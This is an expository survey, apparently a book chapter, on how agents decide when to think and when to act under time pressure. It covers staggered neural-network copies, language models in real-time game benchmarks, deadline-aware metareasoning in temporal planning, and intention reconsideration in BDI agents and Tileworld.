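Suppose a game runs at 60 steps a second and a neural network takes a tenth of a second, or six steps, to choose an action. If it makes one choice after another, it acts on 600 of the 3,600 steps in a minute, and the default policy controls the other 3,000. In the worst case, where the default is always a poor choice, the loss from inaction is proportional to the number of steps the default controls. More training does not reduce that number, so even an agent that has learned everything about the game loses the same amount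 every minute.

The loss from delay depends on how predictable the world is. Riemer and colleagues find the most likely outcome of each action in each state, and let *p* be the lowest of these probabilities. If choosing takes *k* steps, their worst-case lower bound on the loss per action is proportional to

1 − *p*^*k*.

In a deterministic world, *p* is 1 and the bound is zero. If *p* is 0.99, the expression is about 0.06 for a delay of six steps and 0.45 for a delay of 60. A slow agent can therefore cope with a fast-changing world if it can predict the changes.

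These two losses have different remedies. Riemer and colleagues remove inaction by running several copies of the network in parallel and staggering their starting times. In the example, each copy takes six steps to choose an action, so six copies started one step apart supply an action at every step. If they all started together, they would finish together, and five of the six actions would go unused. Even with staggering, each action still responds to the world as it was six steps earlier. A copy also starts work before the others have finished, so it cannot take their choices into account.

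The experiments used simulated real-time versions of video games, with "do nothing" as the default action. In Tetris, where pieces keep falling, networks with a million or more parameters did no better than random play if they made one choice at a time. With staggering, far larger networks still earned much higher rewards. Results in other games depended on how predictable the game was. In Boxing, where the opponent behaves very randomly, delay made it hard to keep playing at a human level, but in the more predictable Krull the agents surpassed human scores despite considerable delay.

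The number of copies needed grew roughly in proportion to the time each choice took, and every copy had its own processor core. Riemer and colleagues assumed ideal hardware and did not study how copies would compete for memory on a shared chip. In initial tests, small networks given the same delay as large ones performed similarly to them. This suggests the experiments measure how much delay a game tolerates, not how much a larger network improves the choices.

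### Language models in games that do not pause

A language model takes more time to think when its reasoning is longer. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that continue while a model reasons. Time is measured in generated tokens, so results do not depend on the computer's speed. The game advances one step after a set number of tokens (32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000), and fewer tokens per step mean more time pressure.

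In Freeway, the agent crosses several lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, it collects apples that soon disappear, while avoiding walls, obstacles and its own growing body. In Overcooked, it prepares soup with a scripted partner. If the agent has no action ready, it keeps moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, and stands idle in Overcooked. Wen and colleagues make the games harder with a longer crossing, more obstacles or a longer kitchen counter.

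They compared three kinds of agent. The fast agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without extended reasoning, and chooses an action at every step of the game. The slow agent uses DeepSeek-R1, which may reason for several steps before it produces a sequence of actions. The combined agent, AgileThinker, runs both models in parallel. Near the end of each step, V3 chooses an action based on R1's unfinished reasoning and the current state of the game. The table gives their scores at medium difficulty, on a scale where 1 is the best result observed in each game.

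| Game | Agent | 32,000 tokens per step | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | fast | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| | slow | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| | combined | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Snake | fast | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| | slow | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | combined | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Overcooked | fast | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| | slow | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
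| | combined | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The fast agent is unaffected by time pressure but plays poorly when the game is difficult. At 8,000 tokens per step, its average score falls from 0.89 on the easy level to 0.15 on the hard one, while the combined agent's score falls from 0.88 to 0.50. In one game of Snake, the fast agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself. The slow agent recognised the trap but was still reasoning about a position from two steps earlier.

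Wen and colleagues write that the combined agent consistently does better as difficulty and time pressure rise. Their scores mostly support this, but the slow agent wins at Snake when it has plenty of time, and the fast agent wins when there is very little. In a further test with DeepSeek-V3.2 on the hard level, at 4,000 tokens per step, the combined agent was slightly behind the fast one in Freeway, further behind in Overcooked and barely ahead in Snake.

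The combined agent also uses more computing power than either agent alone, because it runs two models at once. But when the two models had to share limited capacity, it still scored 0.72, 0.58 and 0.85 in the three games. It scored well above either agent alone in Freeway and Overcooked, and somewhat above the fast agent in Snake.

When R1, the slow model, had to stop reasoning after 4,000 tokens, its average score was 0.01, because it usually produced no action. Its reasoning was close to what Dean and Boddy called a one-shot procedure, which has no value until it finishes. V3 could use R1's unfinished reasoning, so the two models together behaved more like an anytime algorithm.

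A gym step of 8,000 tokens lasts about six minutes at the speed Wen and colleagues measured. They repeated the comparison with a real clock and steps of that length, and the combined agent again scored highest in all three games. Games this slow still test whether an agent can act on time, but they don't show how well it would play at normal speed.

### Frontier models under faster clocks

Newer tests use much faster clocks. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 50 tasks in games and on simulated websites, such as steering a snake or winning a live auction. When the world ran on an ordinary clock, the best success rate was 44%. GPT-6 Astra was the most reliable model, completing 36% of the tasks in all three attempts.

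Tang and colleagues also ran six of the models in two other conditions, one with the world paused during reasoning and one with a token clock that advanced one second for every 64 tokens. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks in the paused world, 30% on the token clock and 14% on the ordinary clock. The token clock doesn't depend on server speed, so slow servers explain only part of the drop from 70% to 14%.

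More reasoning helped all six models when the environment paused while they reasoned. On the token clock, more reasoning raised Kimi-K3's success rate from 24% to 36% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 44% to 30%. Models did not reliably adjust their reasoning to the time available. In a board game with a ten-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit but kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.5 seconds. Thinking too long was the main cause of 19% of all failures on the ordinary clock. In another 13%, the model made the wrong choice between acting and waiting.

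Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, ran the same 100 small games at different speeds. They designed the games so that a delay between seeing and acting could make an action less useful. The table shows the percentage of games that GPT-6 Astra solved at the highest difficulty.

| Speed of the game | Low reasoning effort | Very high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 | 9 |
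| 64 times slower | 42 | 57 |
| Paused while the model thinks | 58 | 75 |

Extra reasoning made almost no difference at normal speed but added 17 percentage points when the game paused. A score from an environment that pauses while the agent computes can therefore be a poor guide to performance in one that keeps running. One of the researchers, who had not seen the games before, solved nine of a sample of 20 at normal speed. How people compare with models depends on the task. In Tang and colleagues' tests, people had a success rate of 72% in games, against 32% for the best model, but only 7% on the websites, against 52% for GPT-6 Astra. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed longer to understand unfamiliar instructions.

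The models may struggle because their training environments pause while they compute. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) proposes training agents in environments that keep running, starting with slow ones and gradually increasing the time pressure.

### Choosing the default and thinking during action

The models differ in what happens while the agent is undecided, and in how much control it has over its own thinking.

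| Model | Default action | Thinking during action | Length of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking as an action | NOP, with effects that depend on the problem | no | the agent decides at each step |
| Parallel planner and robot | the old policy, or reflexes outside the envelope | yes | the agent chooses a planning strategy |
| One-step delay | the action chosen one step earlier | yes | always one step |
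| Staggered copies | a preset policy | yes, in several copies | depends on the network |
| Real-Time Reasoning Gym | the same direction, or standing idle | only in the combined agent | the model decides, sometimes up to a limit |

The exam student fits the first row because she cannot plan while writing an answer, and her default is to leave the page unchanged while the clock runs. Dudley would do better with parallel planning. When rescuing Nell, he spent two steps at the tracks setting the exact times of his last actions. If he had done this while running, he could have saved her at step 40 instead of step 42.

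Parallel thinking makes the choice of default more important, because the agent may follow the default for a long time. Standing still is safe for a robot in an empty corridor but not for someone crossing a road. Continuing as before can be just as bad. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), which tests language models in games that keep running, gives the example of Mario moving towards an enemy while the model decides whether to jump.

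In Riemer and colleagues' model, the agent cannot change its default policy. Dean and colleagues' robot can, since each new policy controls it while the planner works on the next. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when Aggarwal and Welleck allowed it to write code. In a game where it had to type on a keyboard whose keys kept moving, it wrote a script that found each key in the image and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Such scripts, acting between Astra's responses, raised the share of games it solved at normal speed from 9% to 31%. It solved 75% when the games paused. The gap remained partly because scripts are hard to write when a program cannot reliably find the relevant part of the image, or when the model cannot prepare for what will happen.

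## Plans that expire before they are finished

A traveller has two half-finished plans for reaching the airport, one by train and one by taxi. The train plan still lacks some details, such as how to get from the airport station to the right terminal. If the traveller is still working these out when the train leaves, the plan becomes useless, and the time spent on it is lost.

Dudley's feasibility test compared all his plans with a single deadline. Here each partial plan has its own deadline. That deadline may be uncertain, because the traveller may discover only at the last step that the plan depends on catching a particular bus. Every minute spent on one plan also leaves less time to finish the other.

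In situated temporal planning, a plan can expire before the planner finishes it. *Temporal Planning while the Clock Ticks* (Cashmore, Coles and colleagues, 2018) described the first planner for this problem. The planner accounts for the agent being unable to act until planning ends, and discards partial plans that it is too late to start. Discarding expired plans doesn't ensure that the planner will finish one in time. If two plans each need five more minutes of planning and both expire in six, a planner that alternates between them will finish neither before it expires.

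### Several searches on one processor

In *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, Shperberg, Coles and colleagues (2019) treat each partial plan as a separate search process. The processes share one processor, so only one can run at a time. For each process, the planner is given the probability that it will find a plan and probability distributions over its running time and its deadline. The actual deadline becomes known only when the process finishes. The objective is to maximise the probability that at least one process finds a plan in time.

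If a process starts at time *b* and runs for *t* units without a break, its chance of finding a plan in time is

*s* = Σ P(running time = *u*) · P(deadline ≥ *b* + *u*),

added up over every running time *u* up to *t*. The planner fails only if every process fails. If the processes are independent, its overall chance of success is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) … (1 − *s*ₙ).

*Situated Temporal Planning Using Deadline-aware Metareasoning* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two processes, which could be the train plan and the taxi plan. The train plan takes either two or five minutes to finish, with equal probability, and the traveller must finish it within two minutes. The taxi plan has a 75% chance of taking two minutes to finish and otherwise takes twenty, and the traveller must finish it within four.

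The taxi plan is more promising, but a traveller who works on it first has only a 75% chance of success, because the train plan expires before they can turn to it. If they start with the train plan, they have a 50% chance of finishing it. If they don't finish it, they still have two minutes for the taxi plan, so their overall chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 87.5%. Switching between the plans every minute gives only 75%, because the train plan expires before they have spent two minutes on it.

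This advantage depends on the two plans being independent. Suppose both are hard to finish for the same reason, so that whenever the taxi plan takes twenty minutes, the train plan takes five. Starting with the train plan then succeeds only 75% of the time, no more often than starting with the taxi plan. In a real search, partial plans often share many actions, so such dependence is likely.

### Finding a good order quickly

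Shperberg and colleagues proved in 2019 that finding the best schedule is NP-hard even if the planner knows every deadline. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, as Conitzer and Sandholm's proof about delivery trucks does, but it turns each item's value into a tiny chance of success.

Known deadlines still help, because the planner loses nothing by running each process in one unbroken block, in order of deadline. If a process with a later deadline comes just before one with an earlier deadline, the planner can swap them. The urgent process then finishes sooner, and the other finishes no later than the urgent one did before, which was early enough. The planner only has to choose the length of each block, and the 2021 paper gives an exact method for this. The method's running time grows with the number of time units before the last deadline, and it is too slow to use repeatedly during a search.

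When deadlines are uncertain, a fixed schedule may not be best. For example, a process may finish early with a plan that turns out to be too late, which leaves time to try a different process. Shperberg and colleagues therefore use a greedy rule that picks only the next process to run.

The rule measures a process's promise by how much it reduces the chance of overall failure per unit of time. Since the chances of failure multiply, the rule takes their logarithms, which add up:

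rate = −log₂(1 − *s*) / *t*.

After two minutes, the train plan has a 50% chance of failure and the taxi plan has a 25% chance, so their rates are 0.5 and 1. The 2019 rule adds to each rate an urgency bonus equal to a constant divided by the plan's expected deadline. With a constant of 10, the train plan scores 10/2 + 0.5 = 5.5 and the taxi plan scores 10/4 + 1 = 3.5, so the train plan correctly goes first.

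However, an expected deadline can be misleading. Suppose the taxi plan has a 75% chance of a two-minute deadline and a 25% chance of a ten-minute one. The average is still four minutes, so the scores don't change, but the traveller should now start with the taxi plan, which gives a 75% chance of success, compared with about 59% for starting with the train plan. In the 2019 tests, the rule worked best with the constant set to zero, which removes the urgency bonus. Even so, it succeeded in 77% of simulated cases on average, compared with 52% for always running the most promising process and 36% for taking turns.

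The 2021 rule measures urgency by what a process would lose by waiting. Its score is the rate now minus the rate after a short delay, multiplied by an adjustable weight. The table uses a delay of two minutes and a weight of one.

| | Train plan | Taxi plan, deadline 4 | Taxi plan, deadline 2 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate now | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rate after the delay | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Score | 0.5 | 0 | 0.85 |

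The rule puts the train plan first unless the taxi plan probably can't wait. In simulations with uncertain deadlines, it succeeded 81% of the time on average, compared with 73% for the older rule. The exact method for known deadlines succeeded 67% of the time when it treated each expected deadline as certain.

### The rule inside a planner

The simulations gave the rule the correct probabilities, but a real planner has to estimate them. Shperberg and colleagues built the 2021 rule into Cashmore and colleagues' planner, which estimates each partial plan's deadline by completing the plan in a simplified version of the problem. The new version treats this estimate as certain and estimates the remaining search time from the size of its prediction errors so far. At the start it has no errors to use, so it uses the old search method for the first 1,000 expansions, each of which extends a partial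 plan by one action in every possible way.

Over 20 runs on a set of standard problems, the new planner solved an average of 181.7 problems, compared with 143.8 for the old one. But 36 of the 38 extra problems came from a single domain, in which one robot carries materials between machines in a simulated factory. The new planner did slightly worse in two other domains, including one in which a robot makes deliveries in an office.

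The score also accounted for only part of the gain. Once the planner has chosen a partial plan, it spends 100 expansions on that plan and its extensions before choosing again. Without this rule, it solved only 131.7 problems, fewer than the old planner. When it kept the rule but ignored the loss from delay, it solved 171.6.

Shperberg and colleagues expected the rule to help most when deadlines are tight but not too tight. In a domain about pipelines, neither the new planner nor the old one solved any problems when the researchers halved the times of external events such as deadlines. When they doubled the times, the new planner solved 10 problems and the old one solved 9. When they quadrupled the times, the two planners were almost equal.

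### Acting before the plan is complete

So far, the traveller has had to finish a plan before leaving home. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) lets the agent start acting while it is still planning. This gives it more time to think, but its early actions may rule out some of its other plans.

In their example, the traveller must reach terminal C within 30 minutes. The train leaves in six minutes and takes 22, with a 20% chance that the traveller will then need a ten-minute bus ride. Working out the train plan takes eight minutes. Going by taxi means a two-minute call, a 20-minute ride and a payment that is equally likely to take one minute or ten. Working out the taxi plan is equally likely to take four minutes or eight. The table shows the chance of arriving on time under four policies, for the 30-minute deadline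 and for a 25-minute one.

| Policy | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a plan before acting | 25% | 0% |
| Commit to the train at once | 80% | 0% |
| Commit to the taxi at once | 50% | 50% |
| Plan the taxi journey for four minutes, then choose | 85% | 0% |

A traveller who insists on a complete plan cannot use the train, because the train leaves two minutes before its plan would be ready. Under the last policy, the traveller works on the taxi plan for four minutes. If they finish it and find that payment is quick, they call a taxi. Otherwise they catch the train and finish the train plan on board. Most of the improvement over 25% comes from being willing to board without a complete plan. The four minutes of planning add only five percentage points, and with a 25-minute limit they would make the traveller late by either route.

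Taking an action too early can rule out a plan that includes that action. In an earlier paper, *Metareasoning for Interleaved Planning and Execution*, Elboher, Shperberg and colleagues (2021) add a lift with no phone reception to the journey. Both plans include taking the lift, but the taxi plan starts with a phone call. In their model, a traveller who takes the lift first can no longer follow the taxi plan, because their actions don't match the start of that plan.

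The model gives each search process a list of the actions it has already chosen and treats the rest of its plan as unknown. It calculates an induced deadline, the latest time at which the remainder could begin, from the overall deadline and the possible lengths of the remainder. For the train plan, this is minute 30 if no bus is needed and minute 20 if one is. The agent can succeed only if it finishes the search and all the actions already on the list by then. At each moment, it can give the next unit of computing time to a process, start the next action on a list, or do both. It again aims to maximise the chance of success.

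This version includes the earlier problem as a special case, so it is also NP-hard. Elboher and colleagues prove that if the agent knows the induced deadlines, one optimal policy is to delay every action as long as possible without missing a deadline, because acting sooner would only rule out other plans earlier.

Their decision method, Max-LET (for "latest execution time"), uses the same idea when the deadlines are uncertain. For each partial plan in turn, it schedules the known actions as late as it can. Any competing plan then has to be ready before the first action that would rule it out. If the traveller boards the train at minute six, for example, the taxi plan is worth working on only until then. This turns the problem back into one of dividing computing time between processes, which the earlier rules can handle. The method then picks the partial plan with the highest chance of success.

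A faster method, demand execution, chooses the next computation as if the agent could not act. It starts an action only when the chosen process would otherwise be too late.

Elboher and colleagues tested these methods on situations from the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. They took their probabilities from 10,000 solved puzzles. When each move took one unit of time, most methods did well, including those that waited for a complete plan. As moves took longer, the waiting methods did worse, while those that could act early held up better. Max-LET with the 2019 greedy rule was among the most successful and took less than a second. Demand execution succeeded slightly less often but was orders of magnitude faster. Solving the problem exactly was infeasible with more than two processes.

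These results assume conditions that favour the agent. It knows how long each action takes and has correct probabilities for its search times and induced deadlines, which are all independent. The world is deterministic, with trains always leaving on time, so the agent is uncertain only about its own planning and the plans it will find.

### Choosing when to act

Agents that use real-time search also act before they have a complete plan. Richard Korf's real-time A*, from 1990, is an early example. In real-time search, each action is due at a set time, so the agent decides only which action to take. The same is true of Ramstedt and Pal's agent, which always had exactly one time step in which to choose. In Elboher and colleagues' model, the agent also decides when to act.

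If the traveller had to commit to a plan after one minute, the train would be the best choice, with an 80% chance of success. Being free to wait raises the chance to 85%, because after four minutes the traveller may know that the taxi plan will work, and the train has not yet left. A fixed commitment time can also be too late. With 25 minutes for the journey, a traveller who could not call a taxi until minute four would have no chance of arriving on time.

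### Errors that the agent cannot undo

*Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, by Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024), describes a planner that can start actions during its search. Its designers found that they could not simply apply the 2023 model, because a planner's estimates can be far wrong early in a search. A bad estimate wastes a few expansions if the planner cannot act while searching, but if it can, the same error may commit it to an irreversible action that makes the goal impossible.

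The new planner therefore considers what it might learn by waiting. It starts an action only if doing so seems to raise the chance of success by more than a set threshold, and only after exploring at least ten partial plans that begin with that action. If an action looks promising but the planner has explored too few of these plans, it explores more of them first. When Coles and colleagues reduced the minimum from ten to one, the planner did worse on fast simulated computers than a planner that waited for a complete plan.

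The planner still had trouble with what Coles and colleagues later called "poisoned chalices", actions that look attractive only because the planner has not explored their consequences. It also evaluated partial plans as if it had to complete them before acting. By that standard, the train plan in the example fails, because it needs eight minutes of planning and the train leaves in six. The planner would have little reason to explore it, even though boarding the train is the best way to gain time.

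Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent Planning and Execution Using Dispatch-Dependent Values*, correct this by alternating between two ways of choosing which partial plan to extend. The first gives priority to plans that seem close to the goal, and the second to plans that would be likely to succeed if the agent had already carried out their known actions. Under the second, the train plan is evaluated as if the traveller were already on board.

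They tested the planners on 100 factory problems each for one, two and three robots, at eight simulated computing speeds. Each row of the table gives the number of successes in 800 attempts. For the first two planners, Coles and colleagues chose the best settings for each speed after seeing the results, while the 2025 figures come from one setting throughout.

| Robots | Wait for a complete plan | 2024 planner | 2025 planner |
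|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 591 | 588 | 593 |
| 2 | 108 | 259 | 267 |
| 3 | 25 | 99 | 112 |

Acting early helped greatly with two or three robots, where the planner had many more possibilities to search. With one robot it made almost no difference overall, but at 50 expansions a second it solved fewer problems. Neither early-acting planner solved more than 33 of the 100 problems at that speed, while the planner that waited for a complete plan solved 85. The three-robot problems remained hard for all the planners, and the 2025 planner solved only 25 of them even at the fastest speed.

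All these tests were simulations in which actions never failed or took longer than expected. Coles and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they were still a long way from using the method on real robots. Some robotics research does not assume that times are known. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) considers a robot that has several outline plans but does not know how long it will take to plan or carry out each action. The robot learns a policy for dividing its planning time among these plans. *PACE* (2026) lets a robot reason while it carries out an action.

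*Trading Plan Cost for Timeliness in Situated Temporal Planning* weighs a plan's cost against the chance of finishing it in time. In *A Formal Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution with Action Costs*, Bensoussan, Shimony and colleagues extend this to agents that can start acting before they finish planning.

### A plan for every starting time

If an agent has time to plan but does not know when it will start acting, it can prepare a plan for each possible starting time. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (Thomas, Shimony and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot waiting for a chef to finish a meal. The robot can take a ten-minute road or a twenty-minute one, but a freight train will block the faster road from 3:20 to 3:40.

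| Meal ready | Best plan |
|---|---|
| before 3:20 | take the fast road |
| 3:20 to 3:30 | take the slow road |
| 3:30 to 3:40 | wait for the train to pass, then take the fast road |
| after 3:40 | take the fast road |

When the meal is ready, the robot only has to look up the answer. Plans that cover every eventuality usually grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Thomas and colleagues prove that their plans grow at most linearly, because only the starting time is uncertain and each action is either possible or impossible at any moment. In their tests on hard route-finding problems, agents that waited until the start to plan often failed, because their plan was out of date by the time they found it.

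This method requires the robot to know in advance when each road will be open, and to have enough time to finish planning before it sets out. The delivery robot can plan while the chef cooks, but Dudley doesn't have that time, because the train is already approaching when he begins to plan.

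## Fixed intentions as a way to save deliberation

Once an agent has chosen a plan, it can save time by not choosing again. Bratman, Israel and Pollack, in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), argue that an agent short of time should settle on plans and stop considering most options that those plans exclude. Such a plan is an intention. *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* quotes Michael Bratman's example of someone who might play basketball in the afternoon. They weigh their desire to play against whatever else they want to do, but once they intend to play, they normally stop weighing the pros and cons.

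Researchers call artificial agents of this kind belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents because the agents store their intentions separately from their beliefs and desires.

### How plans limit further thinking

The agent in Bratman and colleagues' model adopts partial plans. For example, someone may decide to buy a book on the way home from a lecture without yet choosing a route or a way to pay. Settling such details far in advance often wastes time, because the agent can't foresee how the world will change.

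A partial plan determines what an agent has to decide next. If the agent has decided to read a certain book today, it has to work out how to get the book. It can compare the library with the bookshop and ignore everything else it might do today. It can postpone this choice, but must make it before the plan becomes impossible to carry out. In its other reasoning, the agent can usually assume that it will do what it has planned. Dudley, the agent in McDermott's example, goes wrong by using this assumption to judge whether the plan itself is still needed.

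Plans also exclude options. New options may arise when the agent fills in a plan or notices a change in the world. A compatibility filter removes those that conflict with the agent's existing plans, and the agent then deliberates about the rest. A partial plan excludes less than a detailed one. If someone plans to spend all their cash at lunch, they can still plan to buy a book, but not to pay for it in cash.

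Filtering out options that conflict with an agent's intentions saves time only if checking an option is much quicker than evaluating it. Suppose an agent has 20 options, and each takes 30 seconds to evaluate but only three seconds to check for conflicts. Evaluating them all would take ten minutes. If the filter removes 16, the agent spends one minute checking and two minutes evaluating the rest. Bratman and colleagues suggest a filter that checks only for overlaps in time and place, which a program can often find efficiently. They also consider filters that sometimes let through a conflicting option or block a compatible one.

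Because the agent makes its plans with incomplete knowledge, it must sometimes reconsider them. A filter override lists the conditions under which an option deserves attention even though it conflicts with a plan. A fire alarm, for instance, should override a plan to attend a meeting. When an option meets one of these conditions, the agent compares it with the conflicting plan and may still decide to keep the plan.

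*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement for agents built on generative AI. The agent works through its plan step by step and reconsiders it only in response to a trigger such as new evidence, a failed precondition or too much risk.

### When the filter helps and when it harms

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when a conflicting option makes it reconsider its plan, and bold when it carries on without reconsidering. They illustrate this with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has come to fix a faulty display and has brought a new picture tube, assuming that the old one has burned out. The table shows six things that could happen next.

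| Rosie's discovery | Reconsiders? | What deliberation does, or would have done | Was Rosie right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| someone has turned the contrast down | yes | changes the plan to a much cheaper repair | yes |
| the old tube can be repaired | yes | changes the plan to a slightly better repair that is not worth the time spent deciding | no |
| the old tube can be repaired but will probably fail again soon | yes | leaves the plan unchanged | no |
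| there is a spare tube on site, worse than the new one | no | would have left the plan unchanged | yes |
| the spare tube is slightly better, and comparing them is easy | no | would have changed the plan, and been worth the time | no |
| the spare tube is slightly better, but comparing them would displace important work | no | would have changed the plan, but not been worth the time | yes |

Deliberation can therefore improve Rosie's choice and still leave it worse off. If Rosie decides to repair the old tube, the repair is slightly better than the one it had planned, but it could have fitted the new tube without deliberating and moved on to its next job sooner.

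No override can be right every time. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever it finds an alternative to replacing one, although this will sometimes waste time. A stricter override would waste less time but miss some savings. Bratman and colleagues point out that a perfect override would leave the agent no need to deliberate about the conflicting options it let through. Since all of them would be worth changing the plan for, the agent could adopt each one at once.

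"Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) suggests that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, the set of conditions under which it reconsiders an existing plan. It could make these conditions stricter after too much fruitless deliberation and looser after too many missed opportunities.

### Tileworld

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld in 1990 to test such policies. It is a simulated grid on which an agent moves tiles into holes and avoids obstacles. Objects appear and vanish at rates the researcher sets, so a hole may disappear while the agent is still deciding whether to fill it.

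Pollack's later study, *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, uses a deliberately artificial world so that researchers can vary one feature at a time, such as the rate of change, without the complications of a real application. The original version of this world left the agent little to deliberate about, because filling holes was its only kind of goal and each hole had a fixed score. Pollack's group therefore added fuel that the agent has to replenish, stockpiles for it to build, and extra points for matching the shape of a tile to the shape of a hole.

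### Bold and cautious agents

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents with fixed policies. A bold agent never reconsiders until it has finished its current plan, and a cautious agent reconsiders before every step. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) reports that bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds and cautious agents did better in very fast-changing ones. It also reports that a more cautious version of its own system did better in a fast-changing simulation but was possibly too cautious for static worlds.

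This result depends on how long planning takes. *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) compared the two policies again on a 20-by-20 grid where the agent only had to reach the holes. Making a plan took zero, one, two or four time steps. Effectiveness was the agent's score divided by the highest achievable score, over 25 trials of 15,000 steps.

The rate of change, or dynamism, is the world's speed relative to the agent's, and it ranged from 1 to 80. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 steps of the world's clock. At a rate of 1, the agent could cross the grid many times before a hole vanished. At a rate of 80, a hole lasted for 3 to 12 of the agent's moves.

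When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a rate of change in the world of about 28, and the cautious agent did better beyond that. Schut and Wooldridge say this fits the intuition that an agent should keep its plan in a stable world and drop it quickly in a changing one. The intuition explains why reconsidering helps little in a stable world, but not why it should make the agent do worse when it takes no time.

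When planning took four steps, the cautious agent suffered most because it had to make a new plan after every move. To reach a hole ten moves away, a bold agent would need four steps to plan and ten to move, or 14 in all. A cautious agent would need five steps for each move, or 50. Constant reconsideration may therefore make an agent do badly even in a fast-changing world, if each reconsideration takes long enough.

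Pollack's own experiment supports this. It compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The least committed agent stopped to weigh every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan. The most committed agent did better on average at every rate. The difference was not enormous, but it was statistically significant except at the slowest and fastest rates.

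The advantage of commitment first grew as the world changed faster, then shrank. In a slow world, the agent saw few new options and usually had time to consider them. As the world sped up, the agent had more options and less time to consider them, so filtering them saved more time. At the fastest rates, the agent could complete only a few tasks, so missing a good opportunity mattered more, and both agents scored very poorly.

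Kinny and Georgeff found that cautious agents overtook bold ones in fast-changing worlds, but Pollack did not. One possible reason is that Pollack's least committed agent spent time weighing each change. In Schut and Wooldridge's experiments, the cautious agent overtook the bold one when planning took no time. Another possible reason is that Pollack's most committed agent could still reconsider occasionally. Pollack's study and Kinny and Georgeff's used different versions of Tileworld, so their rates of change are not directly comparable.

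### A control function for reconsidering

Wooldridge and Parsons (1998), in *Intention Reconsideration Reconsidered*, formally model an agent with separate mechanisms for deliberating and for selecting actions. At each moment, a control function determines whether the agent deliberates, which may change its intentions, or acts on the intentions it already has.

They define what it means for an agent to be optimal relative to its task environment. Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999), in *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, summarise the condition for deliberating optimally. In symbols, let *I* be the agent's current intentions and δ(*I*) the intentions it would have after deliberating. The control function should choose

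- deliberation, if δ(*I*) ≠ *I*;
- action, if δ(*I*) = *I*.

An agent cannot normally apply this test directly, because it would have to deliberate to find δ(*I*). An observer can use the test afterwards to judge the agent, and a designer can look for signs that deliberation is likely to change the agent's intentions.

Parsons and colleagues use two such signs in a simulated robot called Milou, which has to take potato crisps from rooms A and B to a laboratory. Milou's navigation system constantly rates, from 0 to 1, how far the robot has achieved its current intention and how suitable its route is. Milou reconsiders when the first number rises or the second falls.

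Room A is slightly nearer, so Milou goes there first. After about 20 seconds it finds the main door closed, and the suitability of its route falls to 0. The navigation system finds another way in through a cluttered corridor, with a suitability of only 0.2. Milou reconsiders and decides to visit room B first, since the door may be open later. When it returns to room A, the door is still closed. Milou reconsiders again, but it has no other errand to do first, so it keeps its intention and takes the corridor.

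Under Wooldridge and Parsons's condition, Milou was right to reconsider the first time but not the second, even though it had the same sign of trouble both times. It could have avoided the second deliberation by first checking whether it had any other errands, although that check would also have taken time. Milou's signs also cover only completed errands and problems with the current route, so if a door opened and offered a shortcut, the part of the robot that reconsiders its intentions would not detect it.

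Bratman and colleagues' classification is stricter than this condition because it also requires the change to be worth the time. When Rosie decides to repair the old tube, deliberation changes its intention, which meets the condition. Bratman and colleagues still count the deliberation as a mistake because the better repair did not make up for the delay.

### Estimating whether to reconsider

Schut and Wooldridge account for deliberation time with Russell and Wefald's value of computation. Their agent treats the next action in its current plan as the default, and reconsiders only if it estimates that deliberating has a positive net value. The agent therefore doesn't have to be always bold or always cautious.

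In Tileworld, they replace the full calculation with a simple rule. The agent reconsiders if

distance to its chosen hole > average distance to a square on the grid ÷ expected number of new holes.

The agent does not see when or where new holes appear, but it knows how often they do, so it can estimate how many have appeared since it last deliberated. Suppose the average distance is nine moves and the agent expects three new holes. It then keeps its plan if its chosen hole is at most three moves away, and otherwise looks for a closer one. If it expects only one new hole, it keeps its plan as long as the chosen hole is at most nine moves away.

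When planning took no time, this adaptive agent did better than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its effectiveness came very close to the bold agent's, though it made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge count the smaller number of moves as an advantage, which is reasonable if moving uses fuel or causes wear, but their measure of effectiveness does not include it.

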